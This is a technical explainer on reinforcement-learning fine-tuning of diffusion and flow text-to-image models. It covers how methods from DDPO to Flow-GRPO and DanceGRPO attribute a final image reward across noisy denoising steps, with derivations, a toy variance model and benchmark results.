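# Reward fine-tuning of diffusion and flow image models: noisy denoising steps and the attribution of reward

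## How image generators denoise, and how rewards fine-tune them

Many current text-to-image systems use diffusion or flow models. These neural networks start with an array of random numbers and turn it into a picture over a series of denoising steps, each of which removes some of the noise while following a text prompt. Pretraining on captioned images teaches the model to produce plausible pictures, but does much less to teach it which of them people prefer, or that the words on a shop sign should be spelled correctly.

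Reward fine-tuning is a later stage of training aimed at those gaps. The model generates images, a scoring program rates them, and an update makes images like the high-scoring ones more likely. The program rates only the finished image, but the update has to change what the model does at individual denoising steps. Deciding how much each step contributed to the score is an attribution problem, which reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

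### The noising path and the velocity field

Training runs the process in the easy direction, from picture to noise. Take a real image x_0, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and blend the two:

x_t = (1−t)x_0 + tε

At t = 0 the blend is the finished image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. Generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, so the early steps are the noisy ones. (Some papers count time the other way.)

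As t grows, the blend moves in a straight line from the image to the noise, in the direction ε − x_0. The network is trained to predict this difference from x_t and t. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard loss, which is the squared distance between the network's output velocity v and ε − x_0.

The network cannot predict this target exactly, because many different pairs of image and noise produce the same blend. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (Ranganath and Singhal, 2026) shows that the network minimizes squared-error loss by outputting the average of ε − x_0 over all the pairs that could have produced x_t. The velocity field gives this average for every x_t and t.

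Because of the averaging, the first steps head towards a blur. Pure noise contains no information about any picture, so at t = 1 the best prediction points away from the average of all images that fit the prompt, and a step against it moves towards that average. As t falls, fewer images are consistent with x_t and the prediction sharpens. Subtracting t times the velocity from x_t gives the clean-image estimate, a prediction of the finished picture. This estimate is vague early in generation, which matters when scoring an image before it is finished.

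Diffusion models came first and are formulated differently. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise or, equivalently, the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images and points towards more likely ones. This score is unrelated to the reward. With Gaussian noise, the two kinds of model are close to interchangeable. The predicted noise is x_t + (1−t)v, and flipping its sign and dividing by t gives the score, so a network that outputs one quantity can be used to compute the others. *Compression as Adaptation* (2026) shows that a flow model trained on the straight path, with noise drawn independently of the image, is a diffusion model with one particular noising process. By convention, however, diffusion samplers add fresh noise at each step and flow samplers do not.

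### Sampling with and without fresh noise

The basic way to generate an image from a flow model is to draw starting noise, evaluate the velocity, take a small step against it, and repeat until t = 0. This solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE). Only the starting noise is random, so the same noise, prompt and model always give the same picture.

The same network also supports a whole family of samplers that add noise along the way, each of which solves a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Ma, Goldstein and colleagues (2024), in *SiT*, write the family in one line, to be run backwards from t = 1 to t = 0:

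dx_t = [v(x_t, t) − ½ w_t s(x_t, t)] dt + √w_t dW_t

Here s is the score, dW_t is fresh Gaussian noise, and w_t ≥ 0 sets how much noise is added. The noise alone would spread out the distribution of images, but the score term pulls each state back towards more likely images at exactly the rate that cancels the spreading. The noisy images at every t therefore have the same distribution as under the ODE, whatever the value of w_t. Setting w_t to zero removes both extra terms and leaves the ODE. Neither v nor s depends on w_t, so a user can choose the amount of noise after training, without retraining the network. This flexibility comes from *Stochastic Interpolants* (2023), by Albergo, Boffi and Vanden-Eijnden. Older diffusion samplers usually tied the noise to the process used in training.

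The guarantee applies only to the distribution at each time, not to individual trajectories, so two runs from the same starting noise with different w_t will usually end in different pictures. It also assumes a perfect network and infinitely small steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out that with a realistic number of steps, the noise removed and the noise added do not quite balance, and the discrepancy compounds from step to step.

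The two samplers are equivalent in theory, but in practice they differ in image quality and in how many network evaluations they need. The SiT experiments compared them on one trained network. With 250 evaluations per image on the straight path, the ODE reached an FID of 34.8 and the SDE 33.6 (FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, and lower is better). The ODE reached good images with fewer evaluations. Pfarr, Timofte and Werner (2026), in *Stochastic Sampling for Generative Diffusion Models*, report the same pattern across the literature. They give the usual explanation that the SDE's fresh noise shrinks errors from earlier steps, which the ODE carries through to the output, but that ODE solvers handle large steps better. They think the SDE needs more evaluations partly because of crude solvers. On ImageNet, their better SDE solver needed at most a quarter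 as many evaluations as the standard one.

A company that serves images pays for every model evaluation, so performance with few evaluations matters most. Except in distilled models, the ODE is the default for fast sampling. It also produces the same image each time from the same starting noise, which helps when a user wants to edit a picture without losing it.

Distillation further reduces the number of steps by training a student model to produce in one to four steps what its teacher produces in many more. *Lens* (2026) describes a standard model that takes 20 steps and a Turbo version that takes four. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* also takes four steps and generates an image in under half a second on modern hardware. *Z-Image* (2025) introduces Alibaba's Z-Image-Turbo, which needs eight evaluations.

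Classifier-free guidance strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. Training occasionally blanks out the prompt, so the network learns a velocity with it and a velocity without it. The sampler then uses ζ times the first plus (1−ζ) times the second. Setting ζ = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's contribution. Guidance at ζ = 1.5 lowered the largest SiT model's FID from 8.3 to 2.06. The standard Lens model uses a guidance setting of 5.0, while the Turbo version uses no guidance. Guidance normally doubles the network evaluations per step. It also moves the images away from the distribution the network learned, so anyone fine-tuning with rewards has to decide whether to generate the training images with it.

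### Turning a score into an update

Reinforcement learning works on choices and their outcomes. To apply it to image generation, most researchers treat each denoising step as a choice, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The situation is the current noisy image, the time and the prompt. The choice is the next, slightly cleaner image, and the policy is the probability distribution from which the sampler draws it. The reward comes only after the last step.

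With a stochastic sampler, each step is a draw from a Gaussian. The network determines the centre, and the fresh noise determines where around that centre the next state lands. A policy gradient makes the draws from successful runs more likely and the draws from poor runs less likely. For one step the update is

A × ∇ log p(next state | x_t, prompt)

where the gradient is with respect to the network's weights and A is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than a baseline. For a Gaussian of fixed width, raising the log-probability of a draw means moving the centre towards it. If the noise happened to push the image one way and the result was good, the update trains the network to push that way itself next time.

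The scoring program doesn't need to be differentiable, so it can be a rule that counts objects or a neural network. However, this method is hardly usable with a deterministic sampler. Each step has no spread around its centre, so there is no step probability of this simple kind to raise, and images vary only because of the starting noise. Liu and colleagues give both reasons for adding noise when they fine-tune flow models.

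Subtracting a fixed baseline from the reward makes individual updates far less erratic without changing the average update. Suppose every image scores between 20 and 24. Multiplying by the raw score would push up the probability of every draw, good or bad, and sampling error would obscure the useful differences. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) usually trains a second network to predict the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) instead generates a group of images for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3.

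The training described so far does not stop the model from drifting towards images that the scoring program overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. The common remedy is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning. When both models take Gaussian steps of the same width, the penalty at each step is proportional to the squared distance between the two centres, and therefore to the squared difference between the two models' velocities.

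Liu and colleagues trained with and without the penalty. When the reward was an automatic test of composition, both versions reached 95% on that test, but DeQA, a separate learned measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was a model of human preferences, image quality did not drop without the penalty, but different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The penalty slowed training.

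### What the rewards measure

Papers in this field usually test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model from Stability AI that takes 40 steps by default. The rewards used to tune it fall into two broad kinds, and several are also used as benchmarks.

PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are learned models of human taste. PickScore is trained on a large set of human choices between two images made from the same prompt, and its single score combines how well the image fits the prompt with how good it looks. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium starts with a PickScore of about 21.7 on the test prompts of Liu and colleagues, and their full training run added about 1.6 points, so a difference of a few tenths is not negligible. ImageReward covers prompt fit, visual fidelity and harmlessness. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) cites HPS version 2.1 alongside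 PickScore when comparing methods. Since all three models predict much the same thing, a gain on one after training on another is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

GenEval and text-rendering accuracy score images using rules. GenEval uses prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes". An object detector, itself a learned model, finds the objects and their colours, and fixed rules then check the count, colours and positions. Before fine-tuning, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 63% overall, ranging from 98% for a single object to 24% for relative position. The Flow-GRPO experiments gave partial credit during training, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75 on counting.

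The text-rendering test prompts the model for a sign with specified words, reads the words off the image, and counts the single-character edits needed to correct them. The reward is one minus that count divided by the length of the target text, with a floor of zero. Rendering "EXIT" as "EXIF" earns 0.75. The untuned model averages 0.59. A rule-based reward like this is hard to game on what it measures, but it doesn't measure anything else in the picture. This is how GenEval training without a KL penalty could reach 95% while the images got worse.

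### One score, many random steps

If a run of ten noisy steps ends with a reward of 0.75, the basic group-relative method gives all ten steps the same advantage. Liu and colleagues object in their survey that equal credit ignores what each step did, since early steps settle the overall structure of an image and late steps refine its details.

Randomness makes this worse. If, ignoring the starting noise, the reward were a sum of ten independent contributions of equal size, one from the noise at each step, then each step would account for a tenth of the variation in reward. Noise at the other steps would account for the rest. That unrelated variation averages out over enough images, so the basic method points in the right direction in expectation, but each additional image requires a full generation run. Individual updates can still adjust a step in the wrong direction. For example, the noise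 at the second step may have helped produce the four giraffes that the prompt asked for, and the noise at the ninth may have smudged the lettering on a sign beside them. If the smudge lowers the score below the group's average, the update makes both noise draws less likely.

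## 2023 to early 2025: one final reward for every denoising step

In May 2023, two research groups independently published nearly the same method for fine-tuning a diffusion model with a policy gradient. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) added a KL penalty. Both methods give every denoising step the same credit, the score of the finished image.

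### Denoising as a chain of decisions

Both groups number the states from x_T, which is pure noise, down to x_0, the finished image. At step t the model draws the next state from a Gaussian:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t ε_t

The network's weights θ determine the centre μ_θ, which also depends on the prompt, though the formulas here leave the prompt out. The width σ_t is fixed in advance, and ε_t is standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. In reinforcement learning terms, x_t (with the prompt and the step number) is the state, x_{t−1} is the action, and the only reward is r(x_0) at the end. The action becomes the next state, so after the starting noise, all the randomness comes from the model's sampling.

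Splitting generation into steps makes it possible to compute a policy gradient, which requires the probability of the model's actions. The probability of a finished image is intractable because countless trajectories could have led to it, but the probability of a single Gaussian step has a simple formula. Reward-weighted regression, an older alternative, runs ordinary diffusion training on generated images and gives more weight to those with high scores. Its training loss only bounds the log-probability of an image, so Black and colleagues consider the method a very approximate way to maximize reward.

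### Why the whole reward multiplies every step

The aim is to raise the expected reward J(θ) = E[r(x_0)]. A trajectory has probability p(x_T) times the product of all the step probabilities p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t). Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm,

∇J = E[ r(x_0) ∇ log p_θ(x_T, …, x_0) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting noise does not depend on θ, so its term vanishes and leaves

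∇J = E[ Σ_t r(x_0) ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) ]

For a Gaussian step, ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) is the noise ε_t divided by σ_t and passed back through the network that computed the centre. Each image therefore contributes T terms, one for each noise draw, and the same number r(x_0) multiplies all of them. (Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, later showed that raising these step probabilities amounts to training the network to match a partly noisy target.)

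Crediting a step with reward due to other steps introduces no error on average. With everything before step t held fixed, the noise ε_t is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its product with any quantity that does not depend on it averages to zero. This removes the reward due to earlier steps and to later noise unrelated to ε_t. What remains is the part of the reward that varies with ε_t, including through its effects on later steps, and this is exactly the effect of moving the step's centre.

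In a single run, however, those products are not zero, which is why individual updates are so noisy.

The formula also holds only for images from the current model, so each batch of images can be used for only one update. To get several updates from a batch, both groups multiply each term by a ratio, the probability of the recorded step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. An exact correction would also involve the ratios of the trajectory's other steps, so using one step's ratio alone is a good approximation only while the two models stay close. PPO's clipping helps keep them close by removing the benefit of moving the ratio further once it leaves a narrow band around 1. Both groups set the band at 1 ± 0.0001, which Black and colleagues call very small by the standards of reinforcement learning.

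### Signal and noise in a toy model

A toy model shows how much the unrelated noise costs. Let each of T steps add a draw ε_k of d independent standard normal numbers, and let the reward be

R = c Σ_k u·ε_k

where u is a unit vector, the one direction that affects the reward, and c sets the reward's scale. Suppose training can shift the centre of step k. The gradient estimate from one image is then Rε_k. The other steps' draws are independent of ε_k and average to zero, so

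E[Rε_k] = c E[(u·ε_k) ε_k] = c u

This is the correct answer, and the signal has length c. To find the noise, take the average squared length of the estimate:

E|Rε_k|² = c² [(d + 2) + (T − 1)d] = c² (Td + 2)

The d + 2 comes from the step's own draw, and each of the other T − 1 steps adds d. Subtracting the squared signal c² leaves a variance of c²(Td + 1). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

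1/√(Td + 1)

The scale c cancels, so multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't help.

With d = 1, the ratio is 0.30 for ten steps and 0.71 for one. Averaging n images multiplies the ratio by √n, so the number of images needed for a given accuracy is proportional to Td + 1. This is 11 for ten steps and 2 for one, so ten steps need 5.5 times as many images. For example, suppose c = 1, the draw at step k is 0.8, and the other nine draws add up to −1.5. The reward is then −0.7 and the gradient estimate is −0.56, although the correct gradient is +1. A single image gives the wrong sign about 40% of the time with ten steps and never with one.

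Images have far more than one dimension. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Black and colleagues tuned, denoises a compressed image of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The table gives the number of images at which signal and noise are equal.

| Numbers per draw (d) | 1 noisy step | 10 noisy steps | 50 noisy steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 51 |
| 100 | 101 | 1,001 | 5,001 |
| 16,384 | 16,385 | 163,841 | 819,201 |

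As the dimension d grows, ten noisy steps go from needing 5.5 times as many images as one step towards needing 10 times as many. But most of the difficulty now comes from the dimension, since even one noisy step needs over 16,000 images.

Real training is nowhere near this bad, mainly because a diffusion model uses one set of weights to compute every step's centre, whereas the toy model adjusts each centre freely. If training could only apply the same shift at all T steps, the gradient estimate would be R Σ_k ε_k, and its signal-to-noise ratio would be 1/√(d + 1) for any T. Adding noisy steps therefore lowers the ratio only when training has to work out what each step should do separately. An actual network is between these two cases because it shares its weights across steps but also takes the time as an input. Real training also does better because the network cannot move all 16,384 numbers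 independently and because training averages over many small updates.

In the toy model, every step also matters equally and the steps' effects add up. In a real trajectory, an early draw changes the input to later steps, and the reward is rarely linear. The toy model leaves out different prompts and random starting noise, both of which add variation in reward that no denoising step caused.

### What DDPO and DPOK achieved

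Each round of DDPO training used only 256 images, each made in 50 denoising steps. Black and colleagues normalized each reward using a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for its prompt, which removes the variation due to some prompts being easier than others.

The simplest rewards were based on file size, which users can't request in a prompt because captions almost never mention it. When rewarded for smaller JPEG files, the model learned to drop backgrounds and smooth what was left. When the reward was a learned aesthetic score, its images of animals changed from photographs to artistic drawings. DDPO reached higher rewards than reward-weighted regression for the same number of scored images on all three tasks (small files, large files and aesthetic quality). For the prompt "wolf", the aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after 20,000 scored images.

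A harder task was to follow prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, wrote a short description of each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The untuned model never succeeded with the dolphin, so it would have had almost nothing to learn from if trained on that prompt alone. It learned to draw the scene by training on many animals and activities together. It also improved on animals, objects and activities absent from training. Nearly all the pictures became more cartoon-like during training, although the prompts didn't ask for cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest that pretraining images of animals doing human things are mostly cartoons, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

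When they updated only the network's prompted prediction but still used guidance to generate images, quality collapsed after the first round. They think each update left the guidance strength miscalibrated. They fixed this by choosing one guidance strength and training the guided combination itself.

The failures were cases of reward hacking. A model rewarded for large files eventually produced pure high-frequency noise. Another, rewarded for drawing the right number of animals, learned to write the number in the picture instead. One image has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, which fooled LLaVA. Black and colleagues' only remedy was to pick, by hand, the last model saved before the images got worse.

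For a more principled safeguard, Fan and colleagues penalized the sum, over all steps, of the divergence between the tuned and original models' Gaussians. They proved that this sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the two models' finished images, which is as intractable as the probability of one image. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit" without the penalty, the images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both the reward and a separate aesthetic score ended up high.

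In most of their experiments, Fan and colleagues trained one model per prompt, on 20,000 images each. For "Four roses", the original model tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. Training made it draw flowers, which raised the ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.12. Training on 183 prompts at once, with 50,000 images, raised ImageReward less, from 0.13 to 0.58. Fan and colleagues list the extra training time and tuning needed for multiple prompts as a limitation.

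They also made an early attempt to reduce the variance. The baseline can depend on the noisy image x_t, because ε_t multiplied by anything fixed before the draw averages to zero. They trained a second network to predict the final reward from x_t and subtracted its prediction at each step, so that a step no longer got credit for a trajectory that was already likely to get a high reward. For the single prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51, and their training curves for many prompts also improved. Researchers returned to learned per-step values in 2026.

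It isn't clear how much the KL penalty mattered. Black and colleagues trained one model without the penalty on four of the DPOK prompts, and the model beat DPOK's published scores on all four. But they also used a much higher learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Their model began to over-optimize on "four wolves in the park" within 25,000 scored images, and its aesthetic score dropped at that point.

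### Generating several images for each prompt

The most direct response to a noisy estimate is to average more of them. Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning*, generate K images for each prompt and compare each one with the average of the others. They call the method LOOP, for leave-one-out PPO. The advantage of image i is

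A_i = R_i − (average reward of the other K − 1 images)

LOOP's advantage equals K/(K − 1) times the difference between R_i and the mean of the whole group. With four images, the factor is 4/3. The advantage is therefore GRPO's group-relative advantage without the division by the standard deviation, multiplied by this constant.

Gupta and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on a benchmark of prompts that assign colours, shapes and textures to particular objects. The table gives average scores on unseen prompts. REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, without probability ratios or clipping.

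| Method | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| REINFORCE | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| DDPO | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LOOP, 2 images per prompt | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| LOOP, 4 images per prompt | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

LOOP's gain with four images per prompt is large, but the comparison holds the number of training prompts fixed, so LOOP generates and scores four times as many images as DDPO. It also takes longer to train. The experiment shows that extra images per prompt are useful when prompts are scarce, but not that LOOP learns more from each image. With two images per prompt, LOOP used twice as many images as DDPO and only matched it.

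The paper's theory also overstates the reduction in variance. In its proof, variance falls by a factor of K², but averaging K independent estimates reduces it by a factor of K. Four images therefore cut the variance to about a quarter, not a sixteenth. In the toy model, this doubles the signal-to-noise ratio for both one step and ten steps. Every step in a trajectory still gets the same advantage, so the method uses more computation to improve accuracy but doesn't change how reward is attributed to steps.

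Image variety can collapse after training without a KL penalty, which LOOP also omits. On four animal prompts, DDPO's images were the least varied, while LOOP's with K = 4 were more varied and scored higher.

### Comparing alternatives at a single step

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output more likely and the other less likely, relative to a reference model. Early versions for diffusion models applied a preference between two finished images to every step of both trajectories, so they had the same attribution problem as DDPO.

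Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, make the comparison at each step instead. Their method, SPO (originally Step-aware Preference Optimization), works as follows:

1. From one noisy image x_t, draw four candidates for x_{t−1}.
2. Score the candidates with a preference model that can judge noisy images.
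3. Train the diffusion model to prefer the best candidate to the worst.
4. Continue generation from a candidate picked at random.

All four candidates share the same earlier steps, and no later steps have been run, so they differ only in the noise at this step. In principle this removes the unrelated variation completely. Choosing at random which candidate to continue from also matters. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the best candidate, or always from the worst, the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 ended up below 19.4, lower than before training. With a random candidate it reached 21.43.

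The drawback is that the method now depends on a model that evaluates half-finished images, while people label only finished ones. Liang and colleagues therefore added equal noise to both pictures in each labelled pair and assumed that the preference still held. This assumption is less reliable at high noise, where little of either picture remains visible. Applying SPO to the entire schedule gave a PickScore of 19.77, below the untuned model's 20.53. Skipping the noisiest quarter gave the score of 21.43.

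But the early steps settle an image's layout, and skipping them limited SPO's gains in composition. On SDXL, a larger diffusion model, SPO raised the score on GenEval's composition prompts from 53% to 55%, while an existing model trained with whole-trajectory DPO reached 60%. SPO did better on aesthetics, raising the score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for the DPO model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not fully capture changes in layout. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) later used a diffusion model as the judge, since such models already work on noisy images. It collected pairs from all but the noisiest 5% of the schedule, and the high-noise pairs proved crucial in its experiments.

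Training SPO's judge and SDXL model took about 234 GPU-hours in total, compared with 4,800 for the DPO model. On SDXL, candidates looked too similar to rank after one step, so Liang and colleagues ran each for four steps before comparing them, which brought noise from three further steps back into the comparison. They also considered SPO unusable for flow models, whose standard sampler has no random steps from which to draw candidates. A stochastic sampler would remove that obstacle.

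### Backpropagating the reward

If the scoring program is a neural network, one can use the chain rule to compute which changes would raise the score instead of inferring them from random trials. The computation starts from the finished image and finds how the score changes with each pixel, then how each pixel changes with the output of the last denoising step, and so on back to the first step. In the toy model, one such backward pass returns exactly c·u for every step, however large T and d are.

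*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced a method of this kind called DRaFT and applied it to all 50 sampling steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4. A survey, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), reports that DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues had rejected backpropagation because they expected it to use too much memory and to be numerically unstable.

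Both concerns were reasonable. A backward pass needs the network's intermediate results from every step, and for large current models these do not fit in memory. The gradient for an early step passes through every later step, and each one multiplies it by a matrix close to the identity. Over many steps the product can grow or shrink exponentially, which makes the gradients for the early steps the least reliable.

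Most methods therefore shorten the backpropagation path. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps, and DRaFT-LV uses just the final one and averages over several noise draws. ReFL, also from 2023, picks a single late step and scores its clean-image estimate instead of the finished image. These shortcuts save memory but provide no direct gradient for the steps that decide the layout. DRTune (2024) covers steps spread over the whole trajectory, but its gradient leaves out how a change at one step would alter the input to the next.

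By 2026 this had become an active line of work on flow models. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, first generate an image with the ordinary deterministic sampler, without tracking gradients, and store every state and velocity. Then they recompute the velocities at a small set S of steps with gradients switched on. In the simplest version, the finished image changes with the weights as

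∂x_0/∂θ ≈ −Σ_{i in S} h_i ∂v_θ(x_i)/∂θ

where h_i is the size of step i. Memory use now depends on the number of steps in S, not on the length of the trajectory, and the formula has no long product of matrices to blow up. It is still an approximation, because it treats each stored state x_i as fixed even though changing an earlier step would have changed it. Another version puts back one link between an earlier and a later part of the trajectory, at the cost of one matrix factor. Wang and colleagues tested three versions on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two models from the FLUX family. All three beat earlier backpropagation methods on most measures of preference, image quality and composition.

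These methods train with the same noise-free sampler that users run, which policy gradients on individual steps cannot do. However, they need a reward with a usable gradient, such as PickScore or ImageReward. GenEval's object counts and the letter edits in the text-rendering test have no usable gradient, so training on them requires a differentiable substitute or a method that needs only the score.

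## May 2025: comparing groups of images in flow models

By 2025 most leading image models were flow models, whose standard sampler lacks the random steps that a policy gradient needs. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu and colleagues) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, at ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong) addressed this by switching to a stochastic sampler during training. Both methods also score each image relative to others made from the same prompt. This technique is GRPO, which researchers had already used to train language models and which needs less memory than PPO.

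### From a deterministic sampler to Gaussian steps

PPO and GRPO both rely on probability ratios between the current model and the model that took the recorded steps. Suppose each step is a Gaussian of width s, and the recorded step landed exactly on its centre. If an update then moves the centre from μ_old to μ_new, the ratio is

exp(−|μ_new − μ_old|² / 2s²)

A sampler becomes deterministic as s goes to zero. Every step then lands on its centre, and the ratio drops to zero if the centre moves at all, whether the move helps or hurts. The finished image still has a probability density, but computing it means tracking how the velocity field stretches and squeezes space, which Liu and colleagues think takes too much computation. Exploration also suffers, because only the starting noise varies and the model does not control it.

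Both papers therefore use the family of stochastic samplers that share the flow model's image distribution at every t. These samplers exist because an added drift can cancel the effect of the noise on that distribution. Fresh noise of size σ_t changes the probability density p at the rate ½σ_t²∇²p. Since ∇p = p∇log p, this rate equals ∇·(p · ½σ_t²∇log p), which has the same form as the change that a drift causes. A drift of ½σ_t² times the score, ∇log p, cancels this change.

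Writing the score in terms of the velocity, as −(x_t + (1−t)v)/t, gives the equation that Liu and colleagues use, run backwards from t = 1 to t = 0:

dx_t = [v + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1−t)v)] dt + σ_t dW_t, with σ_t = a√(t/(1−t))

The constant a is Flow-GRPO's noise level, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.7 after trying several values. For a step of length h, the sampler computes

x_{t−h} = x_t − h[v + (σ_t²/2t)(x_t + (1−t)v)] + σ_t√h ε

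where ε is standard normal noise. Everything except the last term is the centre μ_θ of a Gaussian, and its width is σ_t√h.

With ten equal steps and a = 0.7, the width is 0.66 at t = 0.9, 0.22 at t = 0.5 and 0.07 at t = 0.1, so most of the randomness enters early. σ_t grows without limit as t approaches 1, so the code has to use some finite value for the first step. With 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not see a difference between images from this sampler and the deterministic one.

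DanceGRPO uses the same equation for flow models but sets σ_t directly, to 0.3, so its noise level is on a different scale from Flow-GRPO's. Flow-GRPO adds more noise than DanceGRPO until t falls to about 0.16, and less after that.

### One round of training

A round of Flow-GRPO works like this:

1. Generate 24 images for one prompt with the stochastic sampler, and store every intermediate state.
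2. Score the finished images.
3. Turn each score R_i into an advantage A_i, by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. For every stored step, compute the probability ratio r between the current model and the model that generated the images.
5. Update the network to raise the average, over all images and steps, of

min(r A_i, clip(r, 1−δ, 1+δ) A_i) − β D_KL

The clip function applies PPO's clipping with a band of 1 ± δ, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. For these Gaussian steps, the penalty is exactly

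D_KL = |μ_θ − μ_ref|² / (2σ_t²h) = (h/2) (σ_t(1−t)/2t + 1/σ_t)² |v_θ − v_ref|²

With Flow-GRPO's choice of σ_t and a = 0.7, the penalty simplifies to about 1.58 h (1−t)/t times the squared difference in velocity. For steps of equal length, the penalty for the same change in velocity is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. It therefore restricts changes to an image's layout much less than changes to its fine detail. The reward part of the update is also uneven across steps.

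DanceGRPO follows the same outline with different settings.

| | Flow-GRPO | DanceGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Images per prompt | 24 | 12 |
| Denoising steps in training | 10 | 25 for FLUX, 50 for Stable Diffusion |
| Steps used for updates | all in the objective | a random 60% |
| KL penalty | β = 0.04 or 0.01 | none by default |

Xue and colleagues skip some denoising steps during training to save computation. Training on only the noisiest 30% of steps produced a disproportionately large share of the improvement from full training, but the resulting model was worse than one trained on all steps. They also found that training with classifier-free guidance was unstable. For FLUX, they turned guidance off while generating training images. Stable Diffusion needs guidance to make reasonable images, so they trained its prompted and unprompted predictions together, which doubles the memory required.

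### What the group comparison removes and what it leaves

Suppose a group of four images has rewards of 0.80, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.93. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is about 0.05, so the advantages are about −1.01, −0.61, 0 and 1.62. The update strongly favors the best image, while the third image affects the update only by helping to set the baseline.

If the spread is ten times smaller, with values of 0.845, 0.847, 0.850 and 0.858, the advantages are exactly the same. A person might not be able to tell these four images apart, but the update treats them as if they differed as much as the first four.

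Errors in the reward model matter much more in the second group. Suppose the reward model overrates the worst image in each group by 0.005. That image's advantage moves from −1.01 to −0.96 in the first group, but from −1.01 to −0.31 in the second, where it is now tied with a better image.

The subtraction does remove the difference between prompts. If one prompt usually scores 0.9 and another 0.4, training on raw scores would reward even bad images for the easy prompt. DDPO already corrected for this with a running average for each prompt, but that requires the same prompt to come up repeatedly. DanceGRPO trains on more than 10,000 prompts, and a group provides a baseline the first time a prompt appears. When Xue and colleagues applied DDPO's objective to a flow model with the stochastic sampler, training diverged every time.

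In both papers, subtracting the group's mean reward still leaves every denoising step of an image with the same credit, as in DDPO.

DanceGRPO removes one more source of unrelated variation by starting every image in a group from the same noise, so the images differ only because of the later steps. Xue and colleagues did this because different starting noise led to instability and reward hacking in video generation. The drawback is that each group contains less of the variety the model will produce in use.

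Since only comparisons within a group count, a reward also has to be accurate at that level. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, examined a reward based on how accurately a model removes noise that has been added to its own finished image. The idea was that a model should do this best on images that follow the prompt. Within a group, however, the reward mostly favoured simple images, and it ranked correct images above incorrect ones 48% of the time, which is about chance. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on it lowered the GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.47, and the images became visibly plainer. (Another team's public model, trained on the same kind of reward, did not deteriorate in this way.)

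### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, above the 0.84 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The counting score rose from 0.50 to 0.95 and the relative position score from 0.24 to 0.99. Separate training runs for each reward raised text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92 and PickScore from 21.7 to 23.3.

Liu and colleagues also tried other ways of learning from the same groups of images, such as ordinary fine-tuning on the best image or DPO on the best and worst. Flow-GRPO did better than all of them. The next best method was a version of DPO that regularly generated new images with the updated model.

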